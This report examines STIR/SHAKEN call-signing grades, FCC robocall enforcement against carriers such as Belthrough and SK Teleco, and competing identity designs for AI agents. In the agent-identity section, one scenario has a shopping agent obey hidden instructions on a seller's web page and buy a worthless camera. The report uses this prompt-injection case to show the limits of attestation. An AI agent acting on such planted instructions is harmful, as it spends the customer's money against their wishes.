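TransNexus measures the share of calls that still have a signature when they reach its customers. That share fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, then rose to 54.8% in August 2026, the highest it has recorded. Some of the rise may come from a change in the sample. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from January 2026* drew on "well over a hundred" carriers, and the August figures drew on "hundreds".

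Some carriers may be using older links on purpose. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* raises the suspicion that signers route calls this way to "launder their identity". Several trade groups told the FCC that scammers do it to make blocking less likely. Nobody has published proof of intent, though, and the reason may be innocent, since carriers usually send each call by the cheapest route, which may include an older link.

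In 35% of traces, the originating provider hadn't signed the call. In some of those traces another carrier had signed it, and in others the originating provider may have had an older network that couldn't sign. The figure is therefore weaker evidence that some carriers are evading the rules than the FCC takes it to be.

### Why a false A costs so little

STIR/SHAKEN's designers expected carriers to protect their reputations. Terminating providers would learn which signers to distrust and treat their calls accordingly, so a carrier that gave false grades would lose business. But the originating provider earns money from each call it carries, and a customer who wants to deceive people will prefer a carrier that gives an A without asking questions. Carriers can also gain by grading too low. ZipDX, Frankel's company, gave the FCC evidence that some do this to reduce scrutiny of their calls.

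STI-GA could counter these incentives by taking away credentials. In 2025 it reported these revocations:

| Reason | Carriers that lost their credential | Reinstated by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid fees | 99 | 40 |
| Missing revenue data, which iconectiv uses to set fees | 99 | 20 |
| Removal from the Robocall Mitigation Database | 7 | not reported |

According to the FCC, by May 2026 STI-GA had never permanently revoked a credential on its own initiative except over fees and revenue data. It had acted on some complaints about false grades, but the carriers fixed the problem and either kept their credentials or got them back. The FCC thinks STI-GA relies too heavily on formal complaints and may be too forgiving.

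STI-GA can reasonably explain some of its caution. In December 2024 the FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 entries from its provider register. STI-GA found only 52 possible matches among the carriers it had approved, and several of those had a second valid entry or were correcting their paperwork. Revoking all 52 credentials at once would have punished some legitimate companies. That is a good reason to check a register entry before acting on it, but it doesn't explain why a carrier that repeatedly vouches for false numbers should keep its credential.

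STI-GA also has a conflict of interest, because its board represents the carriers it polices and their fees pay its costs. The certification authorities have a similar conflict, since they issue certificates to the companies they may need to refuse. FCC staff have heard that some of these authorities issue a disproportionate number of certificates to carriers that give false grades. The FCC calls this evidence anecdotal and has asked for more. It knows of no certification authority that STI-GA has suspended or removed.

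Revocation isn't always effective either. TransNexus reports that a small number of providers kept signing calls with revoked certificates. A terminating provider can notice this only if it checks for revocation.

### What the FCC proposed in May 2026

The FCC gives two explanations for false grades. It says in one paragraph that the primary cause is vague criteria, and in the next that the main driver is dishonest carriers. The difference matters, because clearer criteria would help a confused carrier but wouldn't stop one that knows it is lying. The proposals cover both:

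- STI-GA would have to investigate applicants' owners, addresses and records before approving them, and refuse those that seem unlikely to follow the rules.
- The Industry Traceback Group and call-analytics firms would send STI-GA evidence about particular carriers. The FCC asks whether ten business days is long enough to review evidence and act on it.
- A carrier could give an A only if it had assigned the number itself or had seen better evidence than a general promise. Lingo's arrangement with its customer would not qualify.
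- Carriers could not deliberately give the wrong grade, or sell higher grades.
- The company that deals directly with the caller would choose the grade, even if it is a reseller with no network of its own.
- Carriers could not deliberately use an older link when an internet-based one was available. They would have to block unsigned internet calls from other US carriers, except public safety calls.

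The FCC favours delegate certificates for numbers that another company assigned. The company that assigned the number issues a certificate to the customer, who shows it to the carrier placing the call. Delegate certificates are probably the most useful of the proposals, because they would replace a carrier's opinion about the number with something other companies can check. They wouldn't help against a fraudster who had rented the number properly.

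Letting resellers choose the grade is riskier because a reseller, though it knows more about the caller than the big carrier does, may depend more on that caller's money. The FCC acknowledges that a big carrier might have to sign a call with an A without knowing whether the grade was accurate. It also asks whether blocking unsigned internet calls would encourage dishonest carriers to connect only through older networks, where the blocking rule wouldn't apply.

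The FCC has apparently not yet adopted these proposals. In September 2026 it proposed a scorecard of how well each provider deals with illegal robocalls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*). In November it adopted stricter conditions for internet-calling companies seeking phone numbers directly (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*). The November rules may do more about rented numbers than any change to the grades would, though they apply to phone companies and not to the people who rent from them.

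### What signing is still good for

If a call arrives with its signature intact, investigators can identify the signer immediately and go straight to the company that probably has the caller as a customer, even if a carrier in the middle won't respond. STI-GA says signatures make traceback faster. It gives no figures and has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the originating provider had signed the call in about two thirds of the 2025 traces.

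A false grade is also evidence against the carrier that gave it. Because Lingo had signed the New Hampshire calls, the FCC could show that the company had vouched for a number it hadn't checked. Without the signature, Lingo could have said it had merely carried the calls.

The grade is a weak but useful clue for call-blocking software. In August 2026, TransNexus classed 1.6% of A calls, 3.8% of B calls and 7.8% of C calls as robocalls. Out of 1,000 typical calls, about 338 had an A, and five of those were robocalls. Another 80 had a C, and six of those were robocalls. A carrier that blocked every call without an A would stop about 27 of the 32 robocalls in the 1,000, but also block about 635 other calls.

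The signer's name can be more informative than the grade. ZipDX told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. Software that tracks each signer's past calls can flag an A-grade call from one of those carriers as suspect and accept a C-grade call from a careful carrier. A C grade can also show where a call entered the internet-based network, which helps carriers find the older links that remove signatures.

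Signing may also have discouraged spoofing. Bercu told Congress that large spoofing campaigns had declined since carriers began signing calls, which fits the fall in spoofing complaints to the FCC. Other measures began around the same time, so we can't attribute the whole decline to signing, and some callers who stopped spoofing probably switched to renting numbers.

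## Identifiers for AI agents

A signature on a phone call identifies a carrier, which other companies and the FCC can usually find. An AI agent could sign its requests in much the same way, but its designers must first decide what the signature should identify. Most current designs identify only one or two of the parties involved, and none can show that an agent is doing what its user wanted.

### Five things an identifier could name

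Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent to buy a used camera for under $500. The agent is one company's product and runs on another company's model. It hires a second agent, run by a camera-resale firm, and the second agent places the same order with a small shop nine times. What the shop can learn from an agent identifier depends on what the identifier names:

| The identifier names | Question it answers for the shop | Why that may not be enough |
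|---|---|---|
| The model | Could other agents have the same fault? | Many unrelated customers use the same model |
| The software product | Whose developers should fix the fault? | They may not know who is running their product |
| The running instance | Which copy should someone stop? | The copy may have existed for only a few seconds |
| The operator's account | Whom can the provider warn or suspend? | The account may be in a false name |
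| A verified person or organisation | Against whom can the shop make a claim? | That person may not have caused the mistake |

Each question has two possible answers, one for each agent. For example, the second agent's account belongs to the resale firm, which can stop the orders without knowing who wanted the camera. But the account doesn't show whether the customer asked for nine cameras, the first agent garbled the request, or the second agent repeated it by mistake. To find out, the shop needs a record that links the two agents' tasks. None of these identifiers makes the agent a legal person, so someone else has to be responsible for the orders.

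Alan Chan and colleagues made the best-known early proposal in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), which would give each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, an identifier that leads to information about that system. They compared this to aircraft, where identifying one Boeing 747 also leads to what is known about other 747s. Someone dealing with an agent could look up its safety certificates, and an investigator could find out whom to contact. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues also proposed binding an agent to a person or company that can be held legally responsible.

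This was a framework, not a finished protocol. The company deploying an agent would issue the identifier, and its design would determine what a recipient could verify, what passed to the next agent and how anyone could withdraw the identifier. Giving every instance an identifier is also a lot of work. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, report that software accounts and credentials already outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1, and some agents create and delete helper agents within a single task.

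Later designs are more specific:

| Design | Who issues the credential | What a recipient can verify | What passes to the next hop | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web requests | The agent's developer, for itself | That someone with a key published at a certain web address signed the request | Several signatures can travel together, but they don't show permission | The developer removes its key |
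| Delegated authorisation | A server that the user's account provider trusts | That the user allowed this agent to do certain things | A new token can name the user and both agents | The server cancels the token or lets it expire |
| Payment credentials | A card network | That the network has registered the agent and the customer has allowed it to pay | The second agent would need its own registration | The network removes the agent, or the bank cancels the token |
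| China's national system | A government information agency | That the agent belongs to a verified person, but not which one | Helper agents can share the first agent's key | Government agencies request a block |

### Signed web requests

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, has a working group called Web Bot Auth. Its main draft is by engineers at Cloudflare and Google. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a procedure that resembles call signing:

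1. The developer creates a private key for signing and publishes the matching public key at a web address it controls.
2. When the agent requests a page, it signs at least the name of the website and the address of its keys. It adds a creation time and an expiry time, preferably no more than 24 hours apart.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website treats the address as the agent's identifier. It can log the address, limit its requests or block it.

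A valid signature shows only that someone holding one of the published keys signed the message. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The developer can also abandon an address and set up another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this; their design is for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

A minimal signed web request is easier to reuse than a phone token, which works for only one call. If an agent signs only the website's name and its own key address, anyone who sees the signature can reuse it for any other request to that website until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that agents also sign the page address and the type of request, but their draft doesn't require it.

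The draft also doesn't require agents to sign the body of a request, which is where a website normally receives the details of an order. The camera shop could therefore have a valid signature from the second agent but no proof that the agent ordered nine cameras rather than one.

Meunier and Major leave delegation to future work, but they give an example in which a user's agent fetches a page through a browser that another company runs. The agent signs the request, and the browser adds its own signature, which also covers the agent's. The website can verify both signatures and learn that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but it can't tell whether the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

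The design has no revocation mechanism. If someone steals a key, the developer can remove the public key from its address, but websites keep copies to avoid fetching it for every request. In the draft's example a copy lasts a day, so the thief could keep signing for up to a day after the removal. Only whoever controls the address can withdraw the key, however badly the agent behaves, so without their cooperation each website has to block it separately.

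A related IETF proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would also let the developer publish a self-reported purpose and expected request rate for the agent.

### Permission that names the user and the agent

Many agents work inside a user's existing accounts. The crudest way to give an agent access is to share the user's password, but then the account's records don't show whether the agent or the user took an action. Delegated authorisation distinguishes the agent's actions from the user's. It builds on OAuth, the standard behind buttons such as "log in with Google".

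In the camera example, the customer would log in to the shop and allow the agent to make purchases of up to $500. An authorisation server would then issue a token, a digital pass that can list the customer, the agent, the permitted actions and an expiry time. The agent would send this token to the shop with each request.

A 2020 extension to OAuth covers handovers between agents. The first agent exchanges its token for a new one that names the customer as the user, the second agent as the current actor and the first agent as an earlier actor. The shop decides whether to allow the order based only on the customer and the current actor, and keeps the earlier agent's name for information. Of the designs here, this comes closest to recording a whole delegation chain. But the server has to recognise both agents, which is much more likely within one company than between two companies that have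 never dealt with each other.

The server can cancel a token, though a shop that checks tokens without contacting the server may accept a cancelled one until it expires. Short expiry times reduce that risk but are awkward for an agent that works for days, because it has to keep renewing its permission after the user has logged off.

### Credentials from card networks

Card networks can combine an agent's identity with permission to spend money. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives a registered agent a token that stands in for the customer's card number and works within limits the customer has approved. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced that October, the agent signs its web requests. Visa vets the agent's provider and lists its public key, which a shop uses to check the agent's signature.

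A card network can therefore remove someone else's agent everywhere at once, which nobody can do under Web Bot Auth. The customer's bank can also cancel one agent's token without replacing the card. In the camera example, the resale firm's agent would need its own registration or have to send its choice back to the first agent to pay for. Either way, the shop would learn that the customer had allowed the agent to spend money, but not whether the customer wanted nine cameras, unless the approved limits ruled that out.

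### Where standards and adoption stand

Neither the IETF nor NIST, the US standards institute, has yet finished a standard for agent identity. The charter of the IETF's Web Bot Auth group (*WG Action*, 2025) covers agents that visit websites made for people. It excludes agent-to-agent interfaces, the identity of the end user, reputation, and ways of spotting bots that don't take part. The group's work would cover the second agent's visit to the camera shop, but not the deal between the two agents.

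The group was supposed to submit its specifications for approval by April 2026. But at a meeting in November 2025, so many people disagreed with the charter that the chairs skipped the detailed proposals and went back to discussing what problem the group was trying to solve, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). The IETF (2026) scheduled 40 minutes in July 2026 for signed requests and 40 for an anonymous alternative. The signed-request design did not become an official working-group draft until 1 September.

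Agents that deal directly with each other can use Google's Agent2Agent protocol, published in April 2025. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its abilities and how others should authenticate to it. Kurtz and Krawiecka find that handovers between these agents give them real access across company boundaries, but still lack accountability records that outsiders can verify cryptographically.

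NIST launched an initiative on agent standards in 2026, and its cybersecurity centre began a project on how software and AI agents should prove their identity and permissions. In April, Kurtz and Krawiecka still expected authoritative US standards to come later.

Some companies already use parts of these designs. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its outgoing web requests, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can check such signatures for its customers. Google Cloud ties an agent's credential to a trusted computing environment, so a thief can't use it elsewhere. But adoption is at an early stage, and most web requests carry no signature. All the software that Meunier and Major list for the current draft comes from one Cloudflare project, while other developers' tools follow an older version.

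There is more agreement that agents should be traceable than on how to make them so. The consensus from an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 includes ten principles for managing the risks of agents, the second of which is traceable identity. It calls for unique, verifiable identifiers and for credentials that have a defined scope, expire, and can't be passed on by the agent. These should let others check who they are dealing with, link actions to an agent afterwards, and step in when something goes wrong.

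The principle also assigns responsibilities. Model developers should report major changes to a model, which would trigger a new check of the agent. Agent developers should build the system that issues credentials, the organisations deploying agents should manage them, and cloud companies should tie them to a trusted environment. The guidance is voluntary, and it doesn't settle which of the five things an identifier should name, or who should refuse a credential to an agent whose operator makes false claims.

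### China's split between name and agent

China has built a national system that tries to make agents traceable without showing operators' names to the companies they deal with. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe how it works for an individual:

1. The person proves their identity once, including with a face check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry gives the State Information Center, another government body, a reference number for that person but not the name.
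2. The person registers each agent's public key with the Center. The Center issues a credential showing that the agent belongs to a verified person.
3. When a service demands it, the agent presents a fresh proof based on that credential. The service checks the proof and keeps it as a record of the request.
4. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority can order the Center to hand over the reference number, and then order the ministry to match the number to a name.

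The ministry's records identify only the person and the Center's identify only the agent, so a hacker or a dishonest official would need access to both sets of records to link them. A legal trace needs only two answers, both from government bodies, while a telephone trace needs one from every company on the call's route.

The protection against the state is much weaker. Both agencies belong to the same government, and no technical control stops an improper order. Neither agency notifies the person, and no single oversight body can currently combine the two agencies' logs to check for abuse. He et al. acknowledge these limits and accept that a cryptographic scheme requiring several parties to cooperate would resist abuse better, but say it would have meant rebuilding the national identity service. The system prevents any one agency from identifying an operator on its own, but it relies on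 Chinese law and institutions to ensure due process.

The system could also trace an agent to the wrong person. Someone can pay or pressure another person to pass the face check, and that person can then register any number of agents. Helper agents that share the first agent's connector also share its key, so a trace can't show which of them acted. A harmful action that doesn't involve a signed message or a proof leaves no record in the system. Registration is also voluntary under current law.

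Victims have to rely on the authorities too. A shop that an anonymous agent defrauds can't find out the operator's name on its own, because any route open to victims would also be open to companies that want to exploit the information. He and colleagues defend this as a necessary trade-off for privacy, but if the shop's loss is small, it could easily be that nobody ever investigates.

He and colleagues come from the company that designed the system and from institutions involved in running it. They wrote their paper before the system's public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026. The paper is therefore evidence that a country can build such a system, but not that it works. They have promised to report how often authorities use the tracing power, where the government allows it, and not to treat a low number as proof of success.

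### How the designs do on the telephone tests

Carriers have a conflict of interest because they earn money from the calls they grade. Web Bot Auth avoids this conflict mainly because it provides less assurance. The developer issues its own identifier, and nobody vouches for the developer. Card networks earn more when agents make more purchases, so they have a reason to admit agents, though fraud would also make banks and shops trust them less. A company that holds a user's account has good reason to protect that user, but less reason to protect strangers the agent contacts. A state agency may face less commercial pressure to approve agents, although in China a joint venture runs the linking service.

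None of the designs rates how well the issuer knows the operator. Under Web Bot Auth, a website can find a signature verified, invalid or impossible to check, but all three results concern only the signature. An OAuth token can describe permissions in detail without indicating how carefully anyone checked the user's identity. In China's system, an agent either has a link to a verified person or doesn't. A shop therefore can't tell an operator who showed a passport from one who gave only an email address, unless it knows the issuer's rules.

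Downstream telephone carriers also caused problems by adding grades that only the originating provider may give. Web Bot Auth handles later signatures better. Each party signs under its own name, the website checks every signature separately, and a party that has altered something covered by an earlier signature can't vouch for that signature. Its weak point is that an agent can take over a task and send only its own signature, in which case the camera shop would see the resale firm and nothing before it. China's shared keys are riskier because a helper agent's signature looks exactly like the first agent's.

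Issuers don't yet have a track record of withdrawing agent identifiers over false claims. Phone carriers that gave false grades have seldom lost their identifiers for long, and Web Bot Auth has no body that could withdraw an identifier. In China, government agencies can request a block that takes effect the next time a service checks the agent's proof, but He and colleagues haven't settled which agencies may ask or how an operator could appeal. Card networks are probably best placed to punish false claims, because an agent they remove can't pay with their cards.

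### A graded statement for agents

The telephone grades could be adapted for agents like this:

| Grade | What the signer states |
|---|---|
| A | We have checked the operator's identity, and the operator has approved a permission that covers this action |
| B | We have checked the operator's identity, but not the permission |
| C | We know only which company or agent sent us this request |

Experience with telephone calls suggests some rules for the grades. The signer should state what it checked, such as a passport or a company registration, because "identity" is otherwise as vague as a customer's right to use a phone number. Only a company whose customer is the operator should give an A or a B. Anyone who passes the request on should add a C and keep the earlier signatures. The signatures should also cover the substance of the request, including the item, quantity, price and delivery address.

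In the camera example, the company behind the shopping agent gives an A to a request for one used camera under $500. The resale firm knows that company but not the customer, so it adds a C. When nine orders arrive with the same permission for one camera, the shop can accept one and reject the other eight. If the company never checked the customer's identity, its signed A is evidence against it, as Lingo's signed A was.

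Now suppose the shopping agent reads a seller's web page that contains hidden instructions to buy a worthless camera for $490, and the agent obeys. Every part of the A attestation is true. The company knows the customer, the permission covers one used camera under $500, and the signature comes from the real agent. Unlike in Lingo's case, only the seller has made a false statement. A trace would quickly lead to the customer, who is the victim.

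A narrower permission would help. If the customer had to approve the exact item, seller, price and address, the agent couldn't switch to a different camera afterwards. But the customer could still approve a misleading listing, and an agent that asks about every detail saves much less time.

At the IETF's November 2025 meeting, Alissa Cooper asked whether website operators care about a bot's identity itself or are using it as a poor stand-in for behaviour. The question matters because agents can be hijacked. Tang and Saadé recommend letting services withdraw an agent's authorisation in response to its behaviour and other signs of risk. This could stop a hijacked agent that suddenly starts sending hundreds of messages, but it would probably miss a single $490 purchase that looks like what the customer asked for.

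### Anonymity

Identifiers can harm people who have good reasons not to be recognised. In the IETF minutes, Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a consumer group's bot that checks what prices an anonymous visitor would see. If the bot has to identify itself, a shop can show it a better price than everyone else gets. Eric Rescorla objected more broadly that anonymous browsing is worth protecting, and wanted the group to focus on shielding websites from heavy traffic instead of telling individual bots apart.

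Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose an alternative in which a bot's operator registers with a vetting body, called an anchor. The anchor might check that the operator is a real company or charge it a fee, and then endorses the bot. The bot shows a website that it has a valid endorsement by using a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing anything more. The website learns which anchor endorsed the bot but not which bot it is, and issues it a credential for a limited number of requests.

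This would deal with much of the traffic problem. According to figures cited by Rescorla and Barnes, bots account for about 35% of Wikimedia's traffic and over half of the traffic Cloudflare sees. The proposal would be far less useful for attribution, because websites couldn't block one particular bot, link its visits or audit its behaviour. Even the anchor couldn't tell which of its customers had made a harmful request, so a website could only complain about the anchor or stop accepting everyone the anchor had vetted. If anchors register bots cheaply and without much checking, one operator can also collect many credentials. The draft is at an early stage and hasn't yet had much security analysis.

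The credential might not even help the consumer group. Unless anchors endorse people as well as bots, a shop that sees the credential can still tell that the visitor is a bot and show bots a different price.

Anonymity makes sense when an agent is only reading public pages, where the worst result is usually too much traffic. It is harder to justify when an agent spends money, opens accounts or contacts strangers, since a victim may need to find whoever is responsible. Websites could require different credentials for different actions, but an agent may then have to identify itself halfway through a task, and the website could connect its earlier visits to that identity.

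### Small developers

Gillmor also warned that the scheme might end up giving well-funded companies easier access to websites. Large developers can register with every service and negotiate with websites that block them by mistake, but a student or a small charity usually can't. Mark Nottingham, who supported the work, acknowledged a related risk that bots would become more centralised as the established ones built up good reputations.

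Web Bot Auth lets anyone with a web address publish a key without approval, whereas phone carriers need approval and pay a fee. *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* (Singh, 2026) covers key directories hosted by another company, which could spare small developers some of the technical work. But signing doesn't help much if websites accept only a short list of famous names. Keeping entry open is also harder in designs where an issuer vets applicants, because checks strict enough to keep out fraudsters will also require time and money from honest newcomers.

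### Agents that carry no identifier

A criminal can choose not to sign requests. Meunier and Major accept this, and say that a missing signature gives a website no information about who sent a request. A website therefore can't treat every unsigned visitor as a suspect, particularly while most legitimate visitors are unsigned.

Identifiers could still help if websites required them for risky actions. A shop could let anyone browse the cameras it sells but refuse automated orders from unidentified agents. Honest agents would then have a reason to sign their requests, and investigators could at least rule them out when an unsigned request caused harm.

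An agent can operate an ordinary web browser and pretend to be a person. A rule that applies only to agents therefore works only if a shop can recognise them, and the Web Bot Auth charter leaves that problem out. The shop could demand identification from every buyer, but human customers would lose their anonymity as well. A criminal might still get through by renting a verified person's account.

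## Gateway providers and removal from the phone network

US authorities can rarely fine or arrest a scam caller who is abroad, and they have little power over the foreign phone company that serves the caller. They do have power over the gateway provider that brings the call into the US network, so since 2022 the FCC has held gateway providers responsible for the calls they let in. It can also order other carriers to stop accepting a gateway provider's calls.

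This approach doesn't require identifying the caller. Nobody identified the Blue-Grace caller, but RGTN, the gateway, needs other US carriers to deliver its traffic. If those carriers stop accepting its traffic, RGTN's foreign suppliers lose that route into the country. They can then look for another gateway, so the policy works only if the FCC cuts off bad gateways faster than callers can find new ones.

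### What gateways have to do

Before May 2022 the FCC only allowed carriers to block suspect traffic. The gateway rules it adopted that month made some blocking compulsory. Besides answering traceback requests and signing unsigned calls, a gateway provider must:

- file a plan for reducing illegal robocalls in the FCC's provider register, the Robocall Mitigation Database
- check the companies that send it traffic
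- block illegal traffic after the FCC notifies it

Several of these duties cover only calls that display a US number. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), a set of proposals from July, explains that they are limited this way because foreign robocalls succeed mainly when people think the call is domestic.

In May 2023 the FCC extended mandatory blocking to every phone company. This closed a gap, because foreign operations can pose as domestic providers.

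Every phone company now also has a duty to check its suppliers, called the know-your-upstream-provider duty. A carrier must take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that no company sending it calls directly is using it to bring a high volume of illegal traffic onto the US network. The FCC let carriers choose the steps and decide what counts as a high volume, on the theory that they would know best how to vet their own suppliers.

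Looking a supplier up in the register is a weak check. TheSwissXperts, which passed the Blue-Grace calls to RGTN, had been in the register as a foreign provider since January 2025, according to the FCC, so RGTN was allowed to take its calls.

### From a notice to compulsory blocking

The FCC's main procedure against a company that lets in illegal calls has four steps:

| Step | Time allowed | What can happen next |
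|---|---|---|
| The FCC sends a notice that lists suspect calls | 48 hours for the company to reduce the illegal traffic effectively | If it fails, any downstream carrier may block all its traffic, after telling the FCC why |
| The company investigates, blocks the traffic and reports back | At least 14 days from the notice | If the report is missing or inadequate, or similar calls continue, the FCC issues an initial order |
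| The company responds to the initial order | At least 14 days | If the response is inadequate or similar calls continue, the FCC may issue a final order |
| The FCC issues a final order | Up to a year after the initial order | All carriers directly downstream must block the company's traffic from 30 days after the order |

The company can avoid blocking if it shows that the calls were legal. If it was neither the originating nor the gateway provider, it has to explain how it knows that and name the company that sent it the calls.

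At the minimum times, the FCC could issue a final order 28 days after the notice. The two cases below took more than six times as long:

| | Belthrough | SK Teleco |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest trace results cited in the FCC's notice or orders | 19 September 2024 | 28 April 2025 |
| Notice | 10 September 2025 | 2 December 2025 |
| Initial order | 19 February 2026 | 20 April 2026 |
| Final order | 12 March 2026 | 12 June 2026 |
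| Days from notice to final order | 183 | 192 |

Belthrough, a company with a Denver address, carried recorded messages that impersonated internet service providers. It was the originating provider for some of the calls and the gateway for others. The FCC sent it a notice by email and certified mail. Belthrough signed for the letter but never replied.

The calls continued after the notice. The Industry Traceback Group ran at least nine more traces that led to Belthrough, now for calls impersonating financial companies and border officials. In response, Belthrough named itself as the caller but also said it had told "the customer" to limit the traffic. These statements can't both be right, and Belthrough identified no one else in its answers.

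Most of the delay came from the FCC. Belthrough's deadline to report was 24 September 2025, and the FCC issued its initial order 148 days later. The FCC received the results of the nine further traces on 21 November, so gathering evidence may explain part of the wait, but the order took another three months. Downstream carriers could have acted much sooner, because the 48-hour deadline had passed in September. At least one of them must have kept taking Belthrough's calls, since there were more calls to trace.

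### Why carriers kept taking SK Teleco's calls

SK Teleco's calls were easy to recognise. In a recording, "Mary" or "Kimberly", supposedly from Walmart, said that someone had ordered a PlayStation 5 for $919.45 and told the listener to press 1 to cancel. Some people who pressed 1 reached a live operator who asked for their social security number. YouMail estimated that the campaign made nearly 8 million calls between January and April 2025.

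The source wasn't hard to find either. According to the FCC, SK Teleco signed over 97% of the campaign's calls that YouMail identified between May 2024 and March 2025. The carriers directly downstream could read those signatures. They also learned about the problem from repeated traces, as the National Consumer Law Center complained in a comment the FCC quotes, but kept accepting the calls.

The FCC thinks some carriers are reluctant to examine suppliers that bring in revenue. The vague wording of the know-your-upstream-provider duty makes it easier to avoid doing so, since a carrier can argue that a few traces don't prove a high volume of illegal traffic.

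Carriers often have a reasonable defence, because they can't listen to the calls they carry and a supplier that sends some scam calls may also send many lawful ones. In 2023 the FCC declined to penalise carriers for calls they "should have known" were illegal, because it thought the standard was unrealistic and might disrupt the market. It is now asking whether to reconsider. The defence is weak in SK Teleco's case, because the downstream carriers could have checked the signatures and traces without listening to any calls.

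SK Teleco told the FCC that it blocked the responsible customers on 12 April 2025. Another company, Mexico IP Phone, had begun carrying the same campaign on 27 March and was its main signer in April and May. The FCC found that the two companies shared a website provider, an email provider, a registered agent and calling equipment or software, and concluded that they appeared to be closely affiliated. If so, SK Teleco could truthfully say it had blocked the customers while its affiliate continued to carry the scam.

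### The faster route through the register

Removing a company from the Robocall Mitigation Database has nearly the same effect as a blocking order, because other carriers must then stop accepting calls directly from it.

For an ordinary defect in a filing, the FCC sends a notice, then an order that gives the company 14 days to fix the problem or defend itself, and then removes the company. If the violation is wilful, the FCC can skip the middle step and remove the company 10 days after a single notice.

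Carriers then have two business days to stop taking the company's calls, compared with 30 days under a blocking order. The final orders against Belthrough and SK Teleco each combined removal with a blocking order, as TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* explains for Belthrough. The two-day deadline therefore made the 30-day one largely irrelevant.

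The register also makes a case against a company easier to prove. Every company declares in its filing, under penalty of perjury, that it will answer traceback requests and cooperate with investigations. If it ignores those requests, the FCC can treat the filing as defective without showing that the company knew the calls were illegal.

The FCC used this power on 13 November 2026 against eight companies that had ignored multiple traceback requests, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). Keith's *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (2026) reported that the agency had by then removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025.

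### Paperwork and illegal traffic

The FCC removed most of those 1,400 companies because their filings lacked required information. In December 2024 it had warned 2,411 filers to correct their entries or explain why they should stay. It removed 185 companies on 6 August 2025 and another 1,203 on 25 August, both times for missing information. Those two orders account for more than nine in ten of the removals since January 2025.

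The second order may have been a significant step against illegal robocalls, as Wiley Rein's *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1200 Providers From Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025) describes it, but the number of companies removed isn't good evidence of that. A company can forget to upload a document without carrying any illegal calls, or hire a consultant to write a perfect plan while carrying millions of them.

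Removals that clearly involve call traffic or tracebacks are much rarer. In 2025 the FCC removed 12 companies for ignoring traceback requests. In 2026 it cut off Belthrough and SK Teleco, and then Digital Solutions, which had failed to deal with suspected illegal robocalls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations*). Mexico IP and the eight November companies bring the total to 24. There may be others. By comparison, 77 providers ignored at least three traceback requests in 2024 alone.

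New companies are also arriving. The register had 10,872 filings on 21 April 2026 and more than 11,000 by July. In 2025 an average of 30 or more new providers appeared in traces each month, more than the 24 removals listed above, which cover nearly two years. The comparison is a little unfair to the FCC, because many companies in a trace only passed on a call. Some businesses in the register aren't phone companies and filed only because their carrier insisted.

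Removing companies for incomplete filings may still have done some good. The FCC suspects that fraudsters submit dummy filings, which belong to no real business, so that they can immediately resume calling under another name when it removes one of their companies. Removing incomplete filings could eliminate some of these dummies. The FCC hasn't said how many of the 1,388 companies it removed in August 2025 were dummies.

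### Would removing 25 carriers be enough?

According to figures the FCC cites, 25 carriers were behind 80% of the illegal calls that ZipDX analysed, and another 20 brought the total to 90%. The first 25 averaged 3.2% of the calls each, compared with 0.5% for the next 20. Twenty-five carriers is equivalent to about 0.2% of the filings in the register, so the FCC could investigate each of them closely.

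The figures describe only the calls that ZipDX collected and judged illegal, which may differ from the calls that do the most harm. A live scammer who makes a few hundred well-chosen calls would barely appear in them. Frankel, who runs ZipDX, already held the position that the figures support, but the SK Teleco case also supports it, because one company signed nearly all the calls in a large campaign.

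A bigger problem is that the list of 25 can change. Suppose a fraudster runs one phone company until the FCC cuts it off, then needs some time to get another one working. The share of time the fraudster spends off the network is

*s* / (*s* + *r*)

where *s* is the number of days needed to set up the replacement and *r* is the number of days each company lasts after the FCC's notice. The table uses two values for *r*: roughly Belthrough's time, and roughly the shortest time the blocking procedure and register removal allow. The set-up times are illustrative.

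| Time from notice to cut-off | Replacement ready in 1 day | In 14 days | In 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 days | Under 1% | 7% | 33% |
| 30 days | 3% | 32% | 75% |

Faster removal helps only if replacements are slow to set up. Even a 30-day procedure barely affects a fraudster with a dummy filing in reserve. The table also makes the FCC look faster than it was, because it starts counting at the notice and leaves out the months of calls before it. The Walmart campaign moved to Mexico IP more than eight months before the FCC sent SK Teleco a notice, so the campaign may never have been off the network.

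### Returning under a new name

A company that the FCC has removed can't file again without the consent of two FCC bureaus. This restricts the company but does little to stop its owners, who can form a new one. Filing is also cheap. The FCC has approved a $100 fee but hadn't started charging it as of July 2026.

The FCC has documented some providers returning under new names. In 2023 it linked One Owl Telecom to two companies that had already received cease-and-desist letters. All three shared staff, internet addresses and customers. The Industry Traceback Group told the FCC in January 2026 that it had found groups of providers that appeared to be the same operation under several names.

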